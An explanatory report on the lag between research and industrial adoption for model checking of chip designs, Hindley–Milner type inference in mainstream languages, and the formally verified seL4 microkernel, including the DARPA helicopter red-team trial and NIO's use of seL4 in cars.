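In 1990 Kurshan taught a course at the Technion in Israel, and four Intel designers who attended invited him to their offices. They gave him a problem from the P5, the processor that Intel later sold as the Pentium. Its cache protocol, the rules that keep copies of the same data consistent, had already been through 13 months of simulation with billions of test inputs and had no known faults. Kurshan modelled the protocol from diagrams that the designers drew on a board. About twice a day for ten days, COSPAN produced a counterexample for the latest version of the model, the designers explained what Kurshan had misunderstood, and he corrected it. The counterexample for version 19 of the model was a real bug in the P5.

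Intel offered $250,000 for the software, but AT&T wanted $2.5 million. The talks failed after a year, but they led the head of AT&T's microelectronics division to ask why a tool so valuable to Intel was of no value to his own engineers. He ordered the CAD group to support it. Very little happened for three years, until Arno Penzias, the head of research at Bell Labs, gave the group $500,000 from his discretionary budget. In 1993 the group released the tool inside the company as FormalCheck.

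Few people at AT&T used the tool. The company decided to sell it after a fierce argument, in which opponents feared that competitors would make better use of it than AT&T did. AT&T's break-up in 1995 then removed most of the internal users, leaving outside customers as the only reason to continue. FormalCheck went on sale in 1998, brought in $4.5 million in nine months and was licensed exclusively to Cadence. IBM had already introduced its own model checker, RuleBase, in 1993. Jasper, a start-up founded in 1999, had more than ten competitors.

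Kurshan long thought the affair was a fluke. Eight years passed between the P5 bug and the commercial release, and little of that time went into finding out whether the method worked.

### The Pentium bug and the spread of model checking at Intel

In 1994 the public learned that the Pentium gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Kurshan calls this a half-billion-dollar bug. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), two Intel engineers, say formal verification of arithmetic has been a focus at the company ever since.

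The bug does less to explain why Intel adopted model checking. Limor Fix, who led work on Intel's verification tools, dates the company's pioneering efforts to 1990, four years before the division error, and Kurshan's visit in the same year shows that its designers were already interested. The error probably made managers readier to pay for formal verification in general. (Costly failures have had a similar effect elsewhere, which a later section considers.)

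From 1995, Intel engineers checked designs with a system called Prover, which combined an improved version of McMillan's model checker with Intel's own specification language. Fix (2008) reports in *Fifteen Years of Formal Property Verification in Intel* that two leading processor teams used it until 1999. It found bugs that other methods would have caught much later or not at all. The teams applied it only to selected parts of each processor, such as complicated new functions and arithmetic units.

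Writing specifications was difficult. Designers tended to restate the details of the circuit instead of saying what it was for, and they had no way to tell whether they had written enough properties. When engineers started early, they found bugs before simulation could begin, but they had to keep rewriting their properties because the design was still changing. Engineers also had to divide each design into modules small enough for the checker. To verify one module, they had to make assumptions about the signals from its neighbours, then verify those assumptions on the neighbours without circular reasoning.

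A later language, ForSpec, let designers write properties as assertions inside the code that describes the circuit. Simulation tested every assertion automatically, and the model checker tried to prove it. An assertion that was too hard to prove was still useful in simulation. According to Fix, putting assertions in the code and linking them to simulation took formal verification at Intel from limited to widespread use.

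### A common language for properties

Outside Intel, a company that wanted to compare two model checkers had to write its properties twice, because every tool had its own language. Few companies would do that for a technique they did not yet trust, and once they had chosen a tool, they could not easily switch.

In 2003 the industry body Accellera introduced a standard for writing properties. Intel donated its ForSpec language to Accellera that year, and large parts of it went into two standards, IEEE 1850 and the assertion language of SystemVerilog. Accellera's committee had set out to choose a single language, but commercial politics left it with three. Kurshan criticises the results but still calls the standard the last great step towards commercial use, because it let customers run competing tools on the same design. Start-ups could also concentrate on checking instead of inventing another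 language. Model checking benefited largely by luck, because the committee's main purpose had been to make simulation easier.

### Proof instead of coverage-driven testing in the Core i7

Intel used formal verification more ambitiously a few years later, in the Core i7. The processor's execution cluster does the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which the chip breaks each program instruction. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel made proof the main check on this cluster.

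In coverage-driven testing, the usual approach, engineers list the situations that seem likely to cause trouble and run random inputs until the tests have reached nearly all of them. But a single instruction on two 80-bit numbers has 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs. Intel replaced all coverage-driven testing for this cluster with proof, but kept the simple early tests and a moderate amount of harder testing.

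For the Core i7, Intel relied mostly on symbolic simulation, which runs the circuit on symbols instead of particular 0s and 1s so that one run covers many inputs. For control logic, whose parts depend heavily on one another, engineers manually wrote the conditions that must hold in every reachable state. Because this method differed somewhat from the automatic search described above, the Core i7 is evidence that proof in general had become competitive with testing, but weaker evidence about model checking in particular.

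The work took about twenty person-years. At any one time five to eight people were working on it, which is about as many as a normal testing team for such a cluster, or slightly more. Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, the lowest number for any cluster in the design:

- One escaped because the specification was incomplete. It did not say what should happen in a case involving negative infinity.
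- Another was in a piece of logic that nobody had verified by the time the design went to the factory.
- In the third case the cluster correctly followed an agreed protocol for communicating with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself was wrong.

Two of these faults came from errors in what the engineers had written down, which no improvement in proof technology would have removed. None involved a proof certifying a circuit that broke its specification. Tests of the whole chip caught two further faults that the proofs had missed. Those tests also checked the proofs' assumptions, many of which the engineers then had to refine.

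*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes comprehensive formal verification of execution clusters as standard in virtually all Intel Core projects of the previous two decades.

### Dating the two phases

| Event | Date | Years since the 1981 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Kurshan's communications chip | 1987–1989 | 6–8 |
| Symbolic model checking published | 1990 | 9 |
| Intel's processor teams start using Prover | 1995 | 14 |
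| FormalCheck goes on sale | 1998 | 17 |
| Standard for writing properties | 2003 | 22 |
| Intel publishes its Core i7 results | 2009 | 28 |

The first industrial use in chip design was Kurshan's communications chip, which he finished eight years after the first paper. The X.25 work came only two years after the first paper, but it checked a hand-made model of existing software. The best end date for the research phase is 1990, nine years after the first paper, because earlier tools could handle a real chip only if an expert simplified it first.

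Routine use is harder to date. The earliest plausible date is 1998, when FormalCheck was first sold. In a volume published in 2008, Kurshan recalled that only five years earlier it had still been unclear whether commercial model checking of hardware would succeed. The latest plausible date is November 2007, when many companies were using it, according to Kurshan's slides *EDA View of Formal Verification* (2007), which name eight suppliers. The middle of this range, 2003, is also the year of the standard. If routine use began then, the uptake phase lasted about 13 years, give or take four or five.

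Other companies moved at different speeds. Paruthi (2010), in *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification*, says that formal verification at IBM grew from a specialised side activity into a core technology. At Alcatel-Lucent in Nuremberg, chip designers regarded it as an "emerging" method until 2007, according to Design & Reuse's *Can you afford to ignore formal analysis?* Adoption was uneven even within Intel. In their presentation *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream*, Intel graphics engineers KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues (2022) ask why adoption rates are still low. Model checking was clearly in routine use by then, but not necessarily in majority use.

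### Were the obstacles procedural or technical?

Kurshan writes that the obstacles to adoption were "procedural, not technical" and that the technology was always far ahead of its use. By "procedural" he mainly means that engineers had to change how they worked. Someone had to specify what each block of a chip should do, and the documents for the whole chip seldom made this clear. The designers knew, but companies thought their time too valuable to spend explaining it to testers. Clarke and Kurshan (1996) had already warned that verification must fit unobtrusively into development and delay it no more than simulation did.

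Kurshan's own account does not fully support the claim. Engineers had to specify separate blocks because model checkers could not handle a whole chip, so this procedural obstacle resulted from limited capacity. Kurshan also says that a tool must be able to handle at least one typical block, since dividing a block further would be too laborious and too likely to introduce mistakes. Tools that stored each state separately could handle about 20 bits of state, and decision diagrams raised that to between 100 and 200. Before about 1990, ordinary teams would therefore have struggled with COSPAN even if the CAD group had given it all the support Kurshan wanted. In his conclusion he says that speed and capacity remain the limiting factors.

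The claim fits the years after 1990 much better. Decision diagrams had often made typical blocks manageable, yet model checking took more than another decade to come into routine use. Equivalence checking, which establishes that two versions of a circuit compute the same thing, is a useful comparison. Its main ideas were in place by about 1980. It also lacked capacity until decision diagrams arrived, and it was a mainstream product by about 2000. Nobody had to write properties for it, because one version of the circuit serves as the specification for the other. Model checking came into routine use perhaps three years later, and even part of that gap may be technical, because the usual form of equivalence checking is an easier computation.

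## How long did Hindley–Milner type inference take to reach mainstream languages?

Roger Hindley, a logician, published the central result behind Hindley–Milner type inference in 1969, and by about 1976 Robin Milner's group in Edinburgh was using a programming language that didn't require programmers to write types. Java did not let programmers leave out the type of a local variable until 2018. The lag from Hindley's paper is about seven years or 49, depending on which event counts as adoption. This history is harder to date than that of Astrée or model checking because language designers can adopt only part of a type system, and most did.

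### One function for many types

A type is a kind of data, such as whole numbers, text or lists of numbers. In a statically typed language, the compiler checks before the program runs that no operation receives the wrong kind of data. Most early statically typed languages required programmers to write down the type of every variable. Lisp, which artificial intelligence researchers preferred, didn't require them to write any types, but type errors showed up only while the program was running, often far from their cause.

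Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, set out to keep Lisp's flexibility without its obscure bugs. A Lisp function that reverses a list works on a list of anything, whereas a strict language such as Algol 68 ruled out that kind of generality. Milner's solution was polymorphism, which allows a type to contain variables. Reversal then has the type

list of a → list of a

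for every type a, where the arrow separates what a function takes from what it returns.

He also had a more specialised reason, which came from his work on a proof assistant called LCF. Its users wrote programs to construct proofs, and he did not want a bug in one of those programs to produce a false theorem. According to *The History of Standard ML* (MacQueen, Harper and Reppy, 2020), he added types to the system's programming language, ML (for "meta language"), so that only the rules of the logic could create a theorem. The type inference that other languages later borrowed was a by-product of this research on computer-checked proof.

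### Working out the type of twice

The following function applies another function, f, two times:

twice f x = f (f x)

If f adds 3, then twice f 10 is 16. The definition mentions no types, but a compiler can derive them.

1. Let p be the type of f and q the type of x.
2. The inner call, f x, gives x to f, so f must be a function that accepts a q. If r is the type of its result, then p = q → r.
3. The outer call gives that result back to f. If s is the type of the final result, then p = r → s.
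4. Both equations describe the same f, so q → r must equal r → s. Two function types are equal only if their inputs match and their outputs match, which means that q = r and r = s. All three are one type, which we can call a.
5. So f has type a → a, x has type a, and the result has type a. Since twice takes f and then x, its type is (a → a) → a → a.
6. Nothing in the definition says what a is, so the type holds for every a.

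Step 4 is an example of unification, which means finding replacements for the unknowns that make two types identical. J. A. Robinson published a general method for this in 1965 for automated theorem proving. His method finds the most general replacements if any exist, and otherwise it fails. A compiler reports that failure as a type error. Suppose a programmer writes twice length, where length takes a list and returns a number. The type a would have to be both a list and a number, so the compiler rejects the program, which would otherwise try to take the length of a number. Applying f to itself also fails, because it requires p = p → r and no finite type contains itself.

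### What Damas and Milner proved

A program can have several correct types. For example, twice has the type (number → number) → number → number, but it also has the more general type (a → a) → a → a, which becomes the first when we replace a with "number". In *Principal type-schemes for functional programs* (1982), Damas and Milner proved that every expression that has a type under ML's rules has a most general one, from which all its other types follow by replacement. They also proved that Milner's algorithm W always finds this type, so if W fails, the expression has no correct type.

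This is a stronger guarantee than Astrée's, since Astrée may fail to prove a harmless program safe. But it holds only relative to the rules, which themselves exclude some harmless programs. Milner's example was a function that applies f to both halves of a pair:

F f (x, y) = (f x, f y)

Suppose a function takes another function, f, and two lists, and applies f to each list. Calling it with list reversal, a list of numbers and a list of words would work when run, but ML rejects the call because f is a parameter, and a parameter has only one type inside the function. Names that a program defines are less restricted. Once a program has defined a function named `twice`, it can use that function on numbers in one line and on lists in the next. This treatment of local definitions was Milner's main addition to Hindley's method.

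The 1982 theorem covered only the part of ML without assignment, the operation that changes what a variable holds. With assignment, a type checker that treats an empty list as a list of any type would let a program store a number in it and take it out as a true-or-false value. Researchers tried increasingly complicated remedies until Andrew Wright proposed a simple one in 1995. His compiler let a definition be used with more than one type only if its right-hand side was already a value, such as a function, rather than a computation still to be done. Applying the rule to more than 200,000 lines of existing code required 31 small rewrites of one kind and a few other edits. Until then, type inference had worked most smoothly in programs that rarely change variables, whereas most industrial programs change them often.

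### From logic to Haskell

*The Principal Type-Scheme of an Object in Combinatory Logic* (Hindley, 1969) proved that every typable expression in combinatory logic, a minimal theory of functions, has a most general type that a mechanical procedure can find. Hindley was working on logic rather than programming. Haskell Curry independently proved the same theorem at almost the same time, and Max Newman had published a procedure for finding types in 1943. Counting from Newman would add 26 years to every figure below, but 1969 is a better start because Hindley proved that the types are the most general ones and used unification to find them.

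Milner knew of none of this when he designed ML's type checker, and he learned of Hindley's work only afterwards. So 1978 can reasonably be counted as a second starting date, like Floyd's rediscovery of Turing's idea in program proof. Milner reported in his 1978 paper that the type checker had already been in use for nearly two years and that it caught a significant proportion of programming errors.

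Academic languages quickly adopted the whole system. *Standard ML* (Harper, MacQueen and Milner, 1986) reports that the language's two-year design ended at a meeting of fifteen people in Edinburgh in May 1985, and that its core was already fully implemented. A committee of researchers defined the first version of Haskell, another language in this family, in 1990.

Industrial use is harder to find. Syme (2020), in *The Early History of F#*, recalls interning at Intel in 1996 and 1997 on Forte, a set of tools for verifying floating-point circuits that was built around an ML-like language. Industrial use therefore began no later than 1996, 27 years after Hindley and 18 after Milner. The users were verification specialists. Syme writes that industry largely didn't notice these languages in the 1990s. People there judged a new language by whether it supported inheritance and whether everything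 in it was an object, and ML did badly on both.

### What each language took over

Hindley–Milner combines polymorphism with inference, and polymorphism reached the mainstream first, under the name of generics. In current Java, a programmer can write twice like this:

```
static <A> A twice(UnaryOperator<A> f, A x) {
    return f.apply(f.apply(x));
}
```

The type is the same as ML's, but the programmer has to write it out, using the variable A four times. The compiler does infer what A stands for when other code calls the function. In `twice(n -> n + 3, 10)`, it works out that A is a whole number.

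People who knew ML and Haskell brought generics to Java and C#. Philip Wadler, one of Haskell's designers, and Martin Odersky developed Pizza, which extended Java with polymorphism and other features from functional languages. They and others cut it down to a proposal called Generic Java, which became the basis of generics in Java 5. In 1999, Syme and his colleagues at Microsoft's Cambridge research laboratory proposed generics for .NET, the company's new programming platform, and cited both designs as competition. The feature took six years to ship. *NET/C# Generics History* (2016) quotes Syme, who called its release "a very close call" because the product group gave the work few people until 2004 and ranked other features higher.

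Designers of mainstream languages added inference in pieces. The table gives the number of years from Hindley's paper and from Milner's.

| Language | Date | What the compiler infers | Years since 1969 | Years since 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML | About 1976 | Everything | 7 | – |
| Standard ML | 1985 | Nearly everything | 16 | 7 |
| Haskell | 1990 | Nearly everything | 21 | 12 |
| Java 5 | 2004 | What type variables stand for in calls to generic methods | 35 | 26 |
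| Scala | 2004 | Local variables, type variables in calls and many results, but not the parameters of named functions | 35 | 26 |
| C# 2.0 | 2005 | The same as Java 5 | 36 | 27 |
| C# 3.0 | 2007 | Also initialised local variables (var) and parameters of small unnamed functions | 38 | 29 |
| F# 2.0 | 2010 | Nearly everything, with some written types where the code uses objects | 41 | 32 |
| C++11 | 2011 | Initialised variables (auto) | 42 | 33 |
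| Swift | 2014 | Initialised variables and type variables in calls, one statement at a time | 45 | 36 |
| Rust 1.0 | 2015 | Nearly everything inside a function body, but not the function's own type | 46 | 37 |
| Java 10 | 2018 | Also initialised local variables (var) | 49 | 40 |

F# is the closest to ML. Syme first tried to bring Haskell to .NET but gave up in 2000, partly because many .NET functions had no suitable Haskell type. He then designed F#, which could use .NET's libraries directly. Its style came from OCaml, a French relative of Standard ML. Microsoft released F# as a supported product in 2010.

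Rust keeps much of the Hindley–Milner method but applies it within one function at a time. A Rust programmer can create an empty list on one line and add a number to it several lines later, and the compiler infers the list's type from the later line. Java's var uses only the line that creates the variable. If that line creates an empty list with no stated type, Java infers a list of Object, its type for any object.

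### Why most languages took less

ML infers types by solving equations, using unification. Java, C# and Scala also have subtyping, which lets a value of one type stand in for a value of a more general type, as a list can stand in for a collection. Their compilers therefore have to solve inequalities, which may have many solutions or no best one. Brian Goetz, Java's language architect, gives a manageable example in *Java Feature Spotlight*. If a program puts a list of text and a set of text into one new list, the compiler looks for the most precise type that covers both, which is a collection of text.

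In other cases, no type is the best choice. *Local Type Inference* (Pierce and Turner, 2000) gives the example of a function that returns something of type X → X, for any X the caller chooses, in a language where whole numbers count as real numbers. If the caller doesn't specify X, the compiler could choose whole → whole or real → real. Neither can replace the other, because the first can't accept 2.5 and the second might not return a whole number. The example therefore has no most general type of the kind Damas and Milner had guaranteed. Researchers had already combined subtyping with Hindley–Milner in several ways, but Pierce and Turner noted that practical checkers based on that work were not yet widespread.

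Overloading, the use of one name for several operations, causes similar trouble. In most languages + works on both whole numbers and reals, so a function that returns x + x could have either of two types, and neither is more general. Milner set the matter aside in 1978. Early Standard ML could not give this function a type, which MacQueen and colleagues say novices found quite mysterious. The 1997 revision assumed whole numbers. Haskell's designers found a more general solution, but Java and C++ programmers overload their own functions freely, and inference would have had to cope with that existing code.

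Designers also left some types for programmers to write because people need to read them. Suppose a colleague changes the body of twice so that it adds 1 at the end. In ML the inferred type silently narrows from (a → a) → a → a to one that works only on numbers, and code elsewhere that used twice on lists stops compiling. Goetz gives this as the reason Java infers types only inside methods. A method's parameter and result types are a contract with other programmers, and a change to the implementation should not alter it by accident. Milner had conceded part of this point in 1978, when he wrote that one could argue convincingly for making programmers declare the types of variables and parameters. ML programmers often write types for the functions a module exports.

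The last reason is error messages. When the compiler combines evidence from distant lines, it reports an error where two pieces of evidence conflict, which may be far from the mistake. MacQueen and colleagues count more than forty publications since 1986, including four doctoral theses, on how to improve these messages. They consider unclear messages mainly a problem for beginners, since experienced ML programmers learn to trace the types in their heads. The problem therefore matters more for a language with millions of users, many of whom are beginners.

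*JEP 286* (Goetz, 2016), the official proposal for Java's var, kept the feature narrow by requiring each variable to have a starting value on the same line. Java's designers could have let the compiler consider every assignment to a variable, but they feared errors that act "at a distance". The restriction made var's behaviour much simpler and gave up little coverage. In the source code of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, 13% of local variable declarations did not qualify for var, mostly because they had no starting value or one that does not determine a type.

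### Local type inference

Pierce and Turner first presented a method based on this compromise in 1998. They thought programmers would most like to stop writing the types that are "both common and silly", such as "whole number" written twice to put a 3 into an empty list. A type on the parameter of an important function, by contrast, is useful documentation, and the compiler ensures that it never goes out of date.

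To find out which kinds were common, they modified the OCaml compiler and ran it on about 160,000 lines of code, including a web browser, a proof assistant and the OCaml system. The compiler filled in a type variable on about every third line. Local variables other than functions appeared about once in 12 lines. In all but one of the programs, local function definitions appeared only once in 66 lines, so asking programmers to write their types would be a small burden.

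Their method passes types only between neighbouring parts of an expression. To infer what a type variable stands for in a call, the compiler compares the types of the arguments with the types that the function expects, and picks the solution that gives the most precise result. The compiler also uses the expected type of an argument to infer types inside it. If a function takes a function from numbers to numbers, for example, a programmer can write the argument as "x becomes x + 3" without giving the type of x. The original version could not handle a call that needed both techniques at once, such as applying "x becomes x + 2" to every item of a list, unless the programmer wrote a type somewhere. Such cases came up on fewer than two lines in a hundred, apart from functions whose argument is trivial.

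Xue, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Local Contextual Type Inference*, name local type inference as the main technique in Java, C#, TypeScript, Flow and Scala. They also say that practice is well ahead of theory, since the compilers accept programs that the original rules excluded. Pierce and Turner's work therefore gives a third starting date. Scala came six years later and C#'s var nine. Odersky, who designed Scala, had published an extension of the method in 2001. The link to Java 5 is weaker, because Generic Java dates from the same year as Pierce and Turner's first paper.

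### Does var count as adoption?

Many programmers would say that var brought them type inference. It lets them leave out types and still have the compiler catch their mistakes, which is what Milner offered users of ML. Goetz describes inference in every language as the same basic process of gathering constraints on unknown types and then solving them. According to Goetz, var was for several years one of the most requested features in Java, because programmers had grown used to it in C#, Scala and later Kotlin. He says its success in those languages was one reason for adding it to Java. Scala's designer had worked on bringing ideas from ML-style languages to Java since Pizza, so Java's var plausibly descends from ML through Scala.

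The technical case against is stronger. Before var existed, a Java compiler already had to calculate the type of a starting value in order to compare it with the type that the programmer had declared. With var, the compiler mostly just gives the variable the type it has calculated. In

```
var y = twice(n -> n + 3, 10);
```

all the real inference happens in the call to twice, and Java could do that before it had var. The declaration needs no unification and produces no general type. Damas and Milner's theorem has no bearing on it, and a language designer who had never heard of Hindley could have invented it.

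Java programmers disagreed about whether type inference would make code easier or harder to read. When Java's designers announced var, some users called it a way of "encouraging laziness" and predicted unreadable programs. In the official style guide, *Local Variable Type Inference*, Marks (2018) concluded that both sides were right, since leaving out a type can remove either clutter or something the reader needs. C# had by then offered the feature for more than ten years, so the research was already usable. Java's delay was due in good part to taste and caution.

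Generics are a better marker of adoption. They contain the polymorphism that Milner described, their development from Pizza through Generic Java is documented, and Java 5 inferred the type variables in ordinary calls. Goetz remarks that some Java developers have never seen those types written explicitly. By this measure, routine use began in 2004, 35 years after Hindley's paper and 26 after Milner's. If the research phase ended with Standard ML in 1985, it lasted 16 years from Hindley's paper or seven from Milner's, and uptake took another 19.

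If reaching the mainstream requires nearly complete inference in a product from a large software company, it took until F# in 2010, 41 years after Hindley's paper. F# has remained a minority language, and the most widely used statically typed languages still require programmers to write the types of most functions. The complete Hindley–Milner system has not reached majority use and probably never will, given what designers have said about interfaces and error messages.

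## How long did the verified seL4 kernel take to reach products?

Researchers in Sydney finished the correctness proof of the seL4 kernel on 29 July 2009. Fifteen years later, in September 2024, the Chinese carmaker NIO began mass production of a car with software built on seL4. The car probably runs a version of the kernel that the proof does not cover.

### What a microkernel does

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. In Linux it includes file systems, network software and device drivers (code that operates particular hardware), so a fault in any of them can crash the whole machine. A microkernel contains only the functions that cannot work outside the kernel. It allocates processor time, controls access to memory and passes messages between programs. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs, and the kernel isolates them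 from one another.

Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, writes in *seL4* (2026) that the kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. He says verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling that size would take about four times the work.

### What the 2009 proof covers

Klein (2009) describes an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does and an executable specification of how it does it. The team derived the executable specification from a prototype in Haskell. They used Isabelle, a proof assistant descended from Milner's LCF, to prove that the executable specification implements the abstract one and that the C code implements the executable one. Together, the two proofs establish that the C code implements the abstract specification.

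The scheduler, which decides what the processor runs next, shows how the levels relate to each other. Suppose programs A and B are ready to run and program C is waiting for a message.

1. **Abstract specification.** The scheduler may pick any program that is ready, or an idle program that does nothing. A, B and idle are all acceptable.
2. **Executable specification.** The scheduler searches a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest. If A has a higher priority than B, it picks A.
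3. **C code.** The code does the same search with arrays and pointers.

The proof must show that every step at a lower level matches a step that the level above allows. To cover all possible states at once, the team had to prove more than 150 invariants, which are conditions that hold before and after every kernel operation. One is that a reference to a kernel object always points to an object of the right type. Proving the invariants took 80% of the effort in the first of the proof's two stages.

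The abstract specification would also allow a scheduler that always picked the idle program, much as the poor specification of the absolute-value function allowed an implementation that always returned 7. The executable specification rules this out by defining the order of priority.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can never crash or enter an infinite loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. They also left the 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel out of the proof. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some versions by checking the compiled kernel against the C code. Further proofs showed that seL4 can stop one program from changing or reading another's data without permission. They do not cover timing leaks, in which a program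 learns something from how long an operation takes.

Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code, and verification found another 144. Many were simple. For example, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF when there was no interrupt, but one line of code checked for zero. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The foundation promotes seL4, but the code has been public since 2014, so anyone could refute the claim by finding one such defect.

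### Eleven person-years or twenty

Accounts of seL4 put the effort for the proof at either 11 or about 20 person-years. Both figures come from Klein. Of the total of about 20, about nine went into research, proof tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the other 11 went into the proof about seL4 itself. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives about 25 person-years, which also includes designing, documenting and writing the kernel.

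Twenty person-years is the better figure for the effort behind the first verified kernel, since the team could not have done the proof without the tools. Klein expected the proof for a second kernel to take six person-years.

Heiser gives seL4's size as 8,500 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. Trustworthy Systems counted 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. That is roughly 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code, including the shared libraries.

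The team argued that this was cheap by the standards of high-security software. Klein quotes a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for one of the stricter levels of conventional security certification, or $87 million for seL4. Trustworthy Systems gives the same rule as $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million, so one of the figures is presumably a mistake. Even at the lower rate, 25 person-years would be cheaper if each cost less than about $350,000. But few products go through certification at that level, and for the rest the proof is an extra cost.

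Changes to the kernel can also be expensive. One new operation that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and verifying it took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. (AI-written proofs may lower such costs, which a later section considers.)

### The helicopter test

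The first prominent trial of seL4 outside the laboratory was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that a red team of professional hackers compromised the original software within an hour and could have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked.

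The helicopter had a flight computer, which controlled the aircraft, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran equipment such as the camera. Over three phases of 18 months each, engineers rebuilt much of the software and put seL4 on the mission computer. They left the camera software on Linux but confined it to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could exchange only certain messages with the rest of the system. They rewrote critical functions, such as communication with the ground, in a language that prevents common memory errors. Boeing's engineers did most of this work, with some support from the researchers.

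The red team then attacked again, with much more help than a real attacker would normally have:

- It had the source code, the design documents and the results of the engineers' own analyses.
- Its members attended design meetings, according to Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*.
- It had root access to the camera's virtual machine, which meant complete control of everything inside.

From there the attackers could crash the virtual machine, but they could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. They found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of the software.

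In February 2017 the helicopter came under cyberattack during a flight near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. A compromised USB device tried to spread a virus from the data-logging software and disable the camera. Rogue camera software tried to change the route and send the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but not the aircraft's safe operation, and that the pilot never touched the controls.

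This is strong evidence that the new design kept attacks contained, but weaker evidence that the kernel proof contributed. The engineers also added authentication, safer code and narrow channels between components, and nobody tried the same design on an unverified microkernel for comparison. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system that the project had not verified, and relied on the mission computer for protection. The security requirements did not cover radio jamming or an attacker who had stolen an authorised user's identity. Although the kernel had a proof, the argument that the whole helicopter was secure remained partly informal.

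### From the helicopter to a car

The team released seL4's code and proofs as open source on 29 July 2014, exactly five years after finishing the first proof. DornerWorks, an American engineering company, has used the kernel in customer work since 2015. In slides from April 2024, Heiser (2024) lists a secure communication device used by several defence forces but does not say when that use began. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* notes that many products cannot be made public, so military use may have started years earlier. The same list includes SureVoice, a system from the company MEP that air-traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains.

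*seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) reports that two or three engineers at NIO started building a prototype on seL4 in 2021. By 2024 the team had grown to about 40. Their system, SkyOS-M, handles vehicle body control in the ONVO L60, which went into mass production in September 2024. According to Heiser, NIO has since extended it to updated versions of other models.

Qu also states in his slides that NIO has deployed SkyOS in more than 600,000 vehicles, but most of these must be cars without seL4. SkyOS is a family of systems, and SkyOS-M, the member that uses seL4, arrived only in the third quarter of 2024, shortly before Qu gave his talk in October. NIO had been shipping three other members in eight models since 2022. Neither Qu nor Heiser gives a separate figure for cars with seL4.

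The total is small compared with that of QNX, an older commercial microkernel system. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) puts the number of cars with QNX at more than 275 million. Carmakers evidently had no general objection to microkernels, so the slow uptake of seL4 needs another explanation.

### Why uptake was slow

Heiser's explanation is that seL4 is very hard to use on its own. It has no file system, no network software and almost no drivers, and he calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Few people have the deep expertise needed to design a good system on top of it. He says most successful deployments came either from close collaboration with seL4's creators or from companies that hired several graduates of his university, UNSW Sydney.

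NIO's experience supports both points. In *Bridging Academia and Industry*, Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy (2024) describe writing their own software to manage processes, devices, files and networks. They also had to imitate many of the standard functions that Linux programs expect. They found turning a prototype into a product at least ten times harder than building the prototype. Qu complains of a continuing shortage of developers who know microkernels.

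Judging by who was involved, there also seem to have been few experts. Dhammika Elkaduwe of NIO co-authored the 2009 paper on the proof, as did David Cock, who now works on an seL4 system for data centres at the Swiss company Neutrality. Boeing is a partial exception, since its engineers were not verification specialists, but they had the researchers' tools and support.

seL4's speed was probably not a major obstacle to its use in products. In Klein's tests, sending a message through seL4 took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a hand-tuned commercial kernel on the same hardware. The proof did not yet cover the fast version of seL4's message code, but later proofs did. When researchers at UCLA tried to verify a kernel in the 1970s, the simplifications they needed made it about ten times slower.

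Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that sells an operating system based on seL4, puts more of the blame on formal-methods researchers. He writes in the 2026 summit abstracts that they promised too much, built tools that were painful to use, and stayed in the laboratory instead of supporting customers. This fits Heiser's account fairly well, because a kernel without drivers is a reasonable research result but few companies could use it without further work.

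Both men are working on remedies. Kry10's system supplies much of what seL4 lacks, and Heiser's group has developed LionsOS, an open-source system made of small, replaceable modules. A second-year student wrote a fast Ethernet driver for LionsOS in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. LionsOS can also run unmodified Linux drivers in virtual machines, though this is somewhat slower.

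Heiser writes that these systems have now dealt with the usability problem. That may be too optimistic, since in early 2026 other companies were only beginning to put LionsOS into products. His group expects to finish verifying LionsOS itself in 2027.

### Do products run the verified version?

The proofs apply only to versions of seL4 built for certain processors with certain options. At first they even depended on the memory addresses of devices. When a DARPA project to make the proofs easier to reuse began, seL4 ran on 29 hardware platforms but had proofs for only five. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) reports that more general proofs then raised the verified share of Arm platforms from 13% to 90% in a year. The developers of one new platform got the proofs without help from a verification expert.

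Supporting several processor cores is harder. Lewis (2024) writes in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* that seL4 is the most highly assured kernel "only when running on a single core". If two cores run kernel code at once, one can change data while the other is using it. The existing multicore version prevents this with a "big lock" that lets only one core run kernel code at a time. Much of the single-core reasoning should still hold if the lock works, but nobody has proved that the lock works.

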